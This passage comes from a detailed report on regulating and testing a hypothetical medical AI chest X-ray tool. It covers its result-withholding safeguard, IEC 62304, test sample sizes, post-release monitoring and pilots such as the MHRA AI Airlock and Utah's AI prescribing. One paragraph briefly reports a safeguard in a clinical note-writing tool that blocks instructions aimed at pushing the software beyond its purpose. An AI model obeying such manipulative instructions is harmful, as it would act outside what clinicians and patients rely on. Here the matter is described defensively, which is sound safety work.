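According to Team-NB, SOUP needs the same activities as the manufacturer's own software, except for detailed design and coding. The manufacturer has to specify what the component must do, test that it does so in this product and keep monitoring it for known problems. For a neural-network library, the specification could require that 100 reference films always produce the same scores to within 0.001. That would catch an update that resized images differently and moved a film's score from 0.031 to 0.029, enough to change a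 withheld result to "no pneumothorax".

The standard has no separate rules for a trained model that a manufacturer buys. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) proposes treating such models as SOUP. It recommends evaluating how the supplier developed the model and lists data that the supplier should pass on so that the manufacturer can evaluate safety itself. For the X-ray tool, that data would include which hospitals and machines produced the training films, because the gate's check for unfamiliar films depends on them.

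Team-NB's document suggests a way to decide how closely to examine the supplier. In its example, a manufacturer relies on the supplier's evidence for an algorithm that detects clinical anomalies, because doing its own clinical evaluation would be costly or difficult. The document classes such a supplier as critical and requires an audit, on site or by questionnaire. A supplier that refused to disclose enough for the gate to work could fail the audit.

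A manufacturer cannot avoid its duties by calling the entire tool SOUP. In 2013 Team-NB wrote that nothing really prevented this if the software met the definition, but warned that it could create more work. IEC ruled this out in 2015 with a note that a medical device software system cannot itself be SOUP.

### Verification, changes and problem reports

Verification means showing that the software meets its requirements. For a control implemented in software, Kaestner recommends that the team first show that the control works, for example that a checksum detects corrupted data, and then estimate how much it reduces the probability of failure. Kaestner suggests 99.9% as a more realistic reduction for a checksum than 100%, because the checksum calculation may itself contain an error.

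For the gate, the first step includes scores just below, at and just above each threshold. It also includes invalid scores, because a small coding choice in how they are handled can defeat the safeguard. A failed calculation can produce the value NaN ("not a number"). In most programming languages, checking whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number returns "false". The table shows how NaN is handled by two rules that give the same result as each other for every valid score.

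| Rule in the gate's code | What the gate does with NaN |
|---|---|
| Withhold if the score is at least 0.03 and at most 0.40, otherwise release | Releases the result |
| Release if the score is below 0.03 or above 0.40, otherwise withhold | Withholds the result |

A detailed design for class C should specify the second rule and explain why. For class B, the standard does not require a documented detailed design, and Team-NB accepts that the design may exist only in the minds of the developers and testers. A new developer rewriting the gate might then choose the first rule without realising that the choice mattered.

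The second step is harder because a software test cannot show how many wrong results fall between the thresholds. The manufacturer needs statistical tests on films to estimate that number.

Each test should be traceable to the risk it addresses. For an invalid score, the record would start with the hazardous situation, in which a doctor relies on a wrong result. It would then list the gate as the software item, NaN as the cause, the second rule as the control, and the test that confirms the rule works. An auditor can then check that every cause in the risk analysis has a control and a test.

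After release, change control requires the manufacturer to assess and approve each change before making it. Team-NB considers this necessary even when developers only tidy the code without altering what it does. Retraining the X-ray tool's model, refitting the temperature or moving a threshold would change which patients get a result without any new code. IEC includes "control data" in its definition of a software item, and the model's weights and the gate's thresholds can reasonably count as control data. The manufacturer should therefore give each set a version number and control it like code.

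The model and the gate also have to change together. Suppose a new model is more accurate but gives doubtful films scores twice as high. The old thresholds of 0.03 and 0.40 would then withhold different films, even though neither program has a bug. The gate-failure requirement guards against this mismatch by allowing a release only for an approved version of the model.

IEC 62304's problem resolution process applies both during development and after release, so a complaint from a hospital goes through the same process as a failed test. The manufacturer investigates the cause, considers the effect on safety, requests a change if one is needed, and looks for trends across reports. It can also reject a report as a misunderstanding or an insignificant event.

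That freedom is risky for a device that withholds results. If a doctor complains that the tool gave no answer for a patient who later deteriorated, an engineer may find that the gate followed its specification and close the report. But IEC 62304 defines an anomaly as a deviation from what is expected based on the specification or on "someone's perceptions or experiences". The doctor expected a result, so the complaint describes an anomaly even if the software worked as intended. Five such reports from one hospital could reveal a badly placed notice or a night shift with no reader.

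### The draft second edition

IEC is preparing a second edition that would replace the three classes with two levels of process rigour, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Level I would roughly correspond to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. The draft also covers health software in general, not only medical device software.

The change would probably make little difference to the work on the X-ray tool. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that IEC's design specification for the new edition puts software that implements a risk control measure in Level II. That includes both the gate and the alert service. Level I would be available only if an early risk analysis found that the software could not contribute to a hazardous situation, which would be hard to justify for a diagnostic tool.

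Merging classes B and C would end arguments over which applies, though perhaps not permanently. According to the Johner Institute, German committee members are discussing whether manufacturers could use their development plans to bring back something like the old classes within Level II.

Sources disagree about whether the draft sets requirements for AI. MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* tells manufacturers to expect explicit life-cycle requirements for AI. IntuitionLabs, citing the German standards and testing organisation VDE, reports that the July 2026 working draft puts this material in an informative annex, which offers guidance but adds no mandatory requirements. An earlier draft from 2025 described a planning process for AI development, which may explain the difference. The July account is more recent and should take precedence, although the text could change again.

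The publication date is just as uncertain. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* announced that the new edition would arrive on August 12, 2026, and MedDeviceGuide also expected publication by August. A later version of Critical Software's page moved the date to late 2026 or after. The standards bodies' records point to a much later date. ISS's *Health software*, the Serbian national standards body's listing of the IEC project, still has the new edition at the committee-draft stage and gives May 29, 2026 as the date for that draft. National committees comment on this early draft, and further drafts and votes follow.

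In the most detailed account, the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and was about to issue a second. The institute expected the final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, slightly later than IEC's forecast of October 2028. In Jama Software's *Webinar Recap IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Kaestner hoped for completion by 2028. These estimates are more credible than the vendors' dates because they fit the project's recorded stage.

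The project has stalled before, and an earlier draft of the second edition was listed as withdrawn by around the end of 2021. A manufacturer developing the X-ray tool now should therefore follow the 2015 text, because that is the version it can claim to meet. If it works to class C, it will already have most of what Level II is likely to require.

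## Testing the safeguard and monitoring it in use

BSI explains that ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that it has implemented each risk control measure and, separately, that the measure is effective. The manufacturer can do the first check as part of design verification and the second as part of design validation.

A gate can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose the X-ray tool's gate withholds the result for every film with a probability between 0.03 and 0.40, as specified. If the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to most of the collapsed lungs it misses, the gate will release those wrong results, and patients will gain almost nothing from it.

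The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock programme with manufacturers to find out how well existing regulation suits AI devices. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes tests of TORTUS, which uses a language model to write clinical notes from recorded consultations. One of its safeguards blocks instructions that would make the software act outside its intended purpose. This safeguard worked well in offline tests full of such instructions but had no significant effect in real use, because users were not trying to manipulate the software.

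A second safeguard removes invented content from the notes. The programme report calls it consistently effective, but the company's own figures, in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), show that it worked less well in real use than in offline tests. It reduced the share of text that strayed beyond the intended purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in offline tests (an 86% cut), and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use (a 55% cut). TORTUS is not a diagnostic tool, but a gate tested only on films chosen to trigger it could also work less well in real use.

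### Five tests and their limits

The team can run five tests on the X-ray tool. Running them in this order makes sense because a fault that the first test would have found can spoil the results of the others.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Whether the tool withholds the result and raises an alert when a part fails | Whether the gate catches the model's mistakes |
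| Known out-of-distribution inputs | Whether the gate stops the unfamiliar films that the team thought of | How it handles kinds that nobody thought of |
| Released-case error by subgroup and site | How often released results are wrong, and for which patients | What happens to patients whose results the gate withholds |
| Simulated use with clinicians | Whether people notice and understand the alert | How they behave after months of use |
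| Silent running in the hospital | The withholding rate and the errors on the hospital's own films | Whether anyone answers the alerts |

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose and watching what reaches the clinician. The software requirements already include tests for a timeout, a failed gate and a failed alert. Testers could add a file that ends halfway down the chest. They could also disconnect the network before the film arrives, after the analysis, and again after the alert has left but before a reader accepts it. The tool passes only if the doctor's screen shows "NOT READ" and either the task reaches a reader or the screen shows whom to call. A log entry of a sent alert is not enough. The most important faults to include are those that still produce a plausible result, such as a film with black and white reversed, which opens normally and gets a score.

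For the second test, the team collects films that fall outside the intended use or might confuse the model. It can draw examples from the Airlock's first phase, which included a trial of monitoring software for commercial chest X-ray AI at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the unusual films there mostly involved jewellery and other artefacts, the patient's position, or the direction of the view. The team should report results for each kind separately. If the gate stops 48 of 50 knee films but only 30 of 50 side views of the chest, the combined figure of 78% hides the gate's weaker performance on side views, which the model is more likely to receive.

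Measuring the error rate among released cases requires films with a known diagnosis, and that reference diagnosis can itself be wrong. Octopath, which examines tissue slides, reportedly detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. If pathologists' readings were the reference, correct extra detections would count as false alarms. For the X-ray tool, a CT scan would confirm or rule out the diagnosis in most cases, but few patients have one, and doctors tend to order it when they are unsure about the film. A panel of radiologists who can also see later scans and notes is a reasonable compromise.

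In simulated use, emergency doctors work through a mock shift with several patients, interruptions and a results list that includes some withheld films. Observers count how many doctors see each notice, how long they take to respond and how many take it to mean a normal film. Even if none of 30 doctors misreads the notice, the true misreading rate could still be as high as 9.5% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). In the earlier risk estimate, a gate that caught half the misses created as many hazardous situations as it prevented if doctors misread 7.5% of the empty fields. Ruling out a rate that high, at the same confidence level, would take 39 doctors without a single misreading.

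During silent running, the tool processes live films in the hospital, but nobody uses its results for care. The team compares the results with reports that radiologists wrote without seeing the tool's output. A month would bring about 820 films, and the gate would withhold results for about 82 of them. That is enough to estimate that the withholding rate is between roughly 8% and 12%, and to check whether the withheld films cluster at night. Only about 16 of the month's films would show a collapsed lung, too few for the team to learn much about misses.

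ISO 14971 does not specify such tests, but IEC 63450, a new standard on testing medical devices that use AI, may. It has reached committee draft for vote. According to DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), its public enquiry in Germany ran from July 24 to September 24, 2026. BSI's listing under the same title cites IEC 62304 as the established source of requirements for testing medical software. The new document adds tests for the AI component. DIN says it covers fixed models and models that learn under the manufacturer's control, with an annex on models that keep learning in the field. Because it focuses on the AI component, it will probably help more with testing the model's scores than with testing the alert or the doctor's response, which manufacturers will still have to test as a usability problem.

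### How many films a claim needs

Suppose the manufacturer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that released results miss under 2% of collapsed lungs. If the true miss rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no misses among n released cases with the disease would be 0.98 multiplied by itself n times. The team needs that chance to be 5% or less:

0.98^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that works is 149, so the team needs 149 cases of collapsed lung in which the gate released a result, and the tool must have detected all of them.

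Only 2% of the hospital's films show a collapsed lung, and the gate withholds results for a quarter of those. Each film therefore has a 1.5% chance (0.02 × 0.75) of being useful, so collecting 149 useful cases takes an average of about 9,900 consecutive films (149 / 0.015), almost exactly a year's work for the example hospital. A team that wants a 90% chance of collecting enough cases would need about 11,000 films.

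With one miss among 149 cases, the manufacturer can no longer claim a miss rate below 2%, only one below about 3.1%. A test that allows one miss and still supports the 2% claim needs 236 released cases, or about 15,700 films. The team has to choose that design before testing starts. If it plans for 149 cases, finds a miss and then keeps adding films until the result looks acceptable, it no longer has 95% confidence.

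The zero-miss test can also reject devices that meet the limit. A tool with a true miss rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 149 cases without a miss. The X-ray tool would almost certainly fail, because with the gate at 90% coverage it misses 8 of the 150 collapsed lungs for which it releases a result, or 5.3%.

Testing each subgroup separately takes many more films. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, testing the same claim would take about 99,000 films, or ten years at one hospital. Loosening the limit to 10% would reduce this to 29 released cases from the group, or about 19,300 films. In the Airlock, the maker of DeepX AI, a triage tool for suspected skin cancer, had this problem with darker skin tones, which are scarce in UK data. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants discussed whether foreign or synthetic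 images could fill the gap, and warned that synthetic images can amplify bias.

Collecting films of known collapsed lungs from several hospitals' archives is much faster than waiting for a year's films to accumulate. But the collection lacks the natural mix of patients, so it cannot show how many films the gate will withhold or how many false alarms it will release. The archived cases may also be easier. For example, some patients will already have a chest drain, and the model may have learned to recognise the drain.

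### Why withheld cases belong in the accuracy figures

A device can improve its reported accuracy by withholding results for more of the difficult cases. This can matter for software such as PANProfiler Colorectal, from the British company Panakeia. It examines slides of bowel cancer for signs of a genetic defect in the tumour, and returns "indeterminate" when it cannot classify a slide with high confidence. The company's Airlock case study reports a sensitivity of 97.86% on 2,636 slides from 791 patients, with a definitive result for 80% of cases.

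The published percentages are consistent only if the company calculated them on the 2,109 slides with a definitive result, where the software found 274 of 280 positive slides. The case study also reports that about 12% of cases were positive. If that applies to all the slides, about 317 were positive, and the software found 274 of them, or 86%. The positive slides with no definitive result are not misses, because the laboratory can still run its usual test, but the laboratory has to find them instead of the software.

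Panakeia was right to put the 80% figure in the same table as the sensitivity. Sensitivity hardly changed between the two versions it compared, at 95.6% and 96.0%, but the share of slides with a definitive result rose from 54% to 81%. A laboratory that looked only at sensitivity would miss the main improvement. The percentages imply that the newer version gave definitive results for about 144 more slides, only seven of them positive, so most of the improvement was in recognising negative slides.

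The case study's confidence intervals are also too narrow. They treat each slide as an independent case, but patients contributed more than three slides each on average, and slides from one tumour tend to succeed or fail together. For the same reason, the 149 cases in the X-ray calculation should come from 149 different patients.

A hospital using the X-ray tool needs to consider four figures together. The table uses the earlier assumptions that nobody acts on 10% of alerts and that readers miss 15% of collapsed lungs on the films they read. The review times are also invented.

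| Figure | Result for a year |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The tool released a result for 9,000 of 10,000 films |
| Released-case error | It missed 8 of 150 collapsed lungs and raised 640 false alarms on the other 8,850 films |
| Outcomes of withheld cases | Of 50 collapsed lungs, readers found 38, missed 7 and never opened the films of 5 |
| Time to clinician review | Readers reported 80% of withheld films within 30 minutes and 10% later. Nobody read the other 10% before the radiologist's ordinary report |

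Only the third row shows that, across all 200 patients, the tool and the readers together found 180, the same number the tool would have found without a gate.

Average review times can mislead in the same way. If the hospital calculates the average only from films that somebody read, it leaves out the 100 neglected films and the service looks prompt. The share of all withheld films read within the deadline is a better measure.

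### What to monitor after release

The ISO 14971 process continues after a device is sold, and ISO describes its post-production activities as a way to monitor whether risk control measures are effective. UK rules on monitoring devices after release have become stricter, but MHRA observes that they are still based on the assumption that changes in performance are distinct and detectable. MHRA also observes that the rules usually lead to action only after an identifiable incident. A gate can deteriorate without such an incident, so its deterioration may not prompt action under these rules.

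The hospital and manufacturer can watch four signals. The limits in the table are examples for the X-ray tool.

| Signal | How to measure it | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding rate | Count withheld films by reason | More than 8 in a day, or fewer than 10 in a week |
| Unanswered alerts | Count withheld films that nobody reads before the ordinary report | More than 10% in a month |
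| Errors found later | Compare every released result with the radiologist's report | Every missed collapsed lung |
| Drift by machine or site | Track image quality, scores and withheld films for each X-ray machine | Six withheld films in a week from a machine that usually has two |

The limit for unanswered alerts comes from the earlier break-even point. If readers miss 15% of the collapsed lungs on the films they open, and nobody opens a share u of the films, the gate reduces misses only while

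u + 0.15(1 − u) < 0.24

This means that u must stay below about 10.6%.

Monitoring each machine separately matters because the hospital's total can hide a problem with one machine. Suppose one mobile machine takes a tenth of the films, and its withholding rate rises from 10% to 40%. The hospital's overall rate rises only from 10% to 13%, or from about 19 withheld films a week to 25, which could easily be chance. On the mobile machine, the number rises from about two a week to nearly eight.

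Misses are too rare for their count to show quickly that the miss rate has risen. The tool normally misses about two collapsed lungs a quarter among its released results. If the rate doubled, an alert threshold of five misses per quarter would have only a 37% chance of catching the change in the first quarter. The team should therefore investigate each miss as it occurs and look for a shared cause, such as one machine or one software version.

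A manufacturer with many hospitals has the opposite problem, because it can detect changes that may be too small to matter clinically. On half a million films a year, a rise in the withholding rate from 10.0% to 10.3% would be statistically significant, yet each hospital would have only one extra withheld film about every 12 days. In all three areas of the Airlock's second phase, MHRA found that statistically detectable changes and clinically important ones are not the same. It recommends justifying thresholds both statistically and clinically.

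FAMOS, the monitoring software in Leeds and Glasgow, tracked the quality of incoming images, the AI's outputs and how often readers agreed with those outputs. Glasgow's films had twice as many artefacts as those in Leeds, and fell into four clusters that probably reflect the four hospitals sending them. Differences like these could raise a gate's withholding rate at one site.

Readers' agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds, although the two groups read a similar mix of cases. The MHRA suggests that the Glasgow readers may have become too reliant on the software. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. The Leeds group had three radiographers with over ten years' experience and one trainee, and read during office hours. With four readers at each site, one person could have caused the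 difference, and the analysis was interim. The trial also did not establish how far a measure should move before someone intervenes.

Participants in the Airlock workshop suggested another sign of declining attention, a fall in the time people spend reviewing the AI's output. For withheld X-rays, the software could record the time between a reader opening the film and reporting it. A drop from four minutes to one might mean that readers are getting careless, or just that they are used to the display. Checking some of the quick readings against the radiologists' reports would help show which.

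Manufacturers should also use monitoring to decide which updates go ahead. Workshop participants discussed predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer and the body that certifies its device agree in advance which changes are allowed and how to test them. NHS England designed such a plan for software that summarises patients' records. A planned update can go ahead only if it meets limits on the same measures that are monitored continuously. For the X-ray tool, a new threshold might have to keep released misses and daily handovers within set limits.

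UK law had no formal provision for these plans during the tests, but draft regulations published in 2026 include one. The rules may change further. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a national call for evidence considered the current framework insufficient. The call received 761 responses, and respondents were self-selected. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock* web page, the Airlock's third phase now focuses on monitoring after release and oversight throughout a device's life.

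### When the withholding rate rises or falls

The withholding rate can rise because, for example, the hospital has bought a new machine, hired radiographers who are still learning, or admitted more patients too ill to stand for an X-ray. The reasons recorded with the withheld films help the team tell these causes apart. More blurred films suggest a cause related to the staff or patients, while more unfamiliar ones suggest the machine. If neither number has changed but more scores fall between the thresholds, the team should look for a change in the model or in the patients' disease.

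A fall in the number of withheld films can be more dangerous than a rise, though it is easier to welcome. Better positioning or a better machine would cause a fall, but so would a fault that makes the gate release everything. An update might also have made the model's scores more extreme, so that wrong results now pass. Or staff may have stopped sending difficult films to the tool because they expect it to withhold them.

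The team should first count the films entering the tool and match each one with a result or a notice. If every film is accounted for, the team can pass a fixed set of doubtful films through the gate and check that it still withholds them. The team should then examine a sample of the kind of films the gate used to withhold but now releases, because waiting for misses to accumulate would take months.

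### When to suspend the device

Before release, the team should write down the conditions for suspending the tool and who can order a suspension, including overnight. Some events justify taking the whole tool out of use at once, such as one patient's result appearing under another's name, or films that produce neither a result nor a notice. If a problem is confined to one machine, the team should withhold all of that machine's results while the others continue. If the problem began with an update, the manufacturer may be able to restore the previous version, together with its thresholds.

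Too many unanswered alerts are a different kind of failure, because the software may be working perfectly. The first step should be to find a reader. If the hospital cannot provide one, the gate no longer has a fallback, and the team must compare the remaining options, including having the emergency doctors read as usual without the tool.

The workshop's participants pointed out that returning to care without AI can be difficult or unrealistic, because hospitals change their staffing and routines around electronic systems. A hospital could test whether it can still work without the tool by switching it off for a planned day each year, with extra radiologists on hand, and recording how long each film waits for a reader.

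After repairing the gate, the team could repeat the fault tests and run the tool silently for a week before restarting it. It could then use the roughly 190 films from that week to check whether the withholding rate had returned to normal. Only about four of them would show a collapsed lung, too few to justify restarting, so the team would also need to understand the fault and test the tool on a larger set of stored films.

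### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah reduces human checking as an AI system gains experience. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had allowed Nolla Health's AI to write initial acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) explained, in connection with an earlier pilot, that the state can temporarily waive specific rules for such trials and that companies must first submit a detailed deployment and safety plan. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* notes that allowing the pilot does not mean the state has certified the technology.

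The AI acne-prescribing system refers patients to a physician when it lacks enough confidence to recommend a treatment, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. It is limited to eight creams and gels for adults with mild to moderate acne.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of physician review in the pilot. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterward, every week. Once the pilot passes 500 patients, the review drops to a monthly check of at least 10%. KDXU instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The review interval determines how long a patient could be using the wrong cream before anyone notices.

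The number of patients limits what each stage can show. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases with no serious errors, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. The later samples provide weaker evidence. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were seriously wrong, a random 10% check would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

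Nolla must also report adverse events within 24 hours and tell the state how often its AI agrees with the reviewing physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The company says agreement exceeded 96% in internal tests. Its chief medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Agreement is useful but can mislead, as the Glasgow readers showed. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve a prescription they would not have written.

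This amount of checking may be proportionate for mild acne, where the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The same schedule would be unsafe for the X-ray tool, because its first 100 films would include only about two collapsed lungs, and its first 500 about ten. Even if the tool missed none of those ten, its true miss rate could still be 26%. A schedule for the X-ray tool should therefore count patients with a collapsed lung and reduce checking only after the results meet a set limit.

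Reducing review also changes the device's risk, even if its code stays the same. MHRA made this point about DeepX AI, whose maker was considering gradually reducing clinicians' confirmation of its results. Utah has set a stricter condition for two other pilots, one for medication refills and one for pelvic-floor therapy. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight.

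### From test results to residual risk

The measured results replace the estimates in the original risk analysis. For the X-ray tool, there were 8 misses among released results and 12 among withheld ones over the year. The total of 20 is no better than without the gate, so the gate has failed its effectiveness check even if the software passed every test.

The manufacturer then has to look for further risk controls. Suppose the hospital adds a second night reader and the share of unanswered alerts falls from 10% to 2%. Readers would then miss about 17% of the 50 withheld collapsed lungs, and total misses would fall to about 16. If one in ten missed patients is seriously harmed, that is still about 1.6 patients harmed a year, far above the earlier example limit of one in 20 years.

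If no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may do a benefit-risk analysis, using data and published literature to judge whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. It should compare the software with the care patients would otherwise get. In the Airlock, some experts wanted transcription software to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted they could not guarantee 99% accuracy themselves.

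If emergency doctors working alone missed 15% of the 150 collapsed lungs on clearer films and 20% of the 50 on harder ones, they would miss about 33 a year, compared with 16 with the tool and the extra reader. The figure of 8 misses on released films is uncertain because the count is small. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 15, which would raise the total from 16 to about 23, still below 33. The manufacturer has to weigh that improvement against the 640 false alarms, the delays, the extra work and the risk that a doctor misreads the notice.

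If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, BSI says the manufacturer can still either modify the device or restrict its intended use. For example, the X-ray tool's manufacturer might exclude patients who have to lie down if tests show that most misses occur on their films. If neither option works, the manufacturer must abandon development.

The judgement that the residual risk is acceptable applies only under the conditions it assumed, which include having two night readers. The manufacturer should state that requirement in the instructions. If the share of unanswered alerts rises to 10% again, the estimate returns to 20 misses a year, and the manufacturer must re-evaluate the residual risk.
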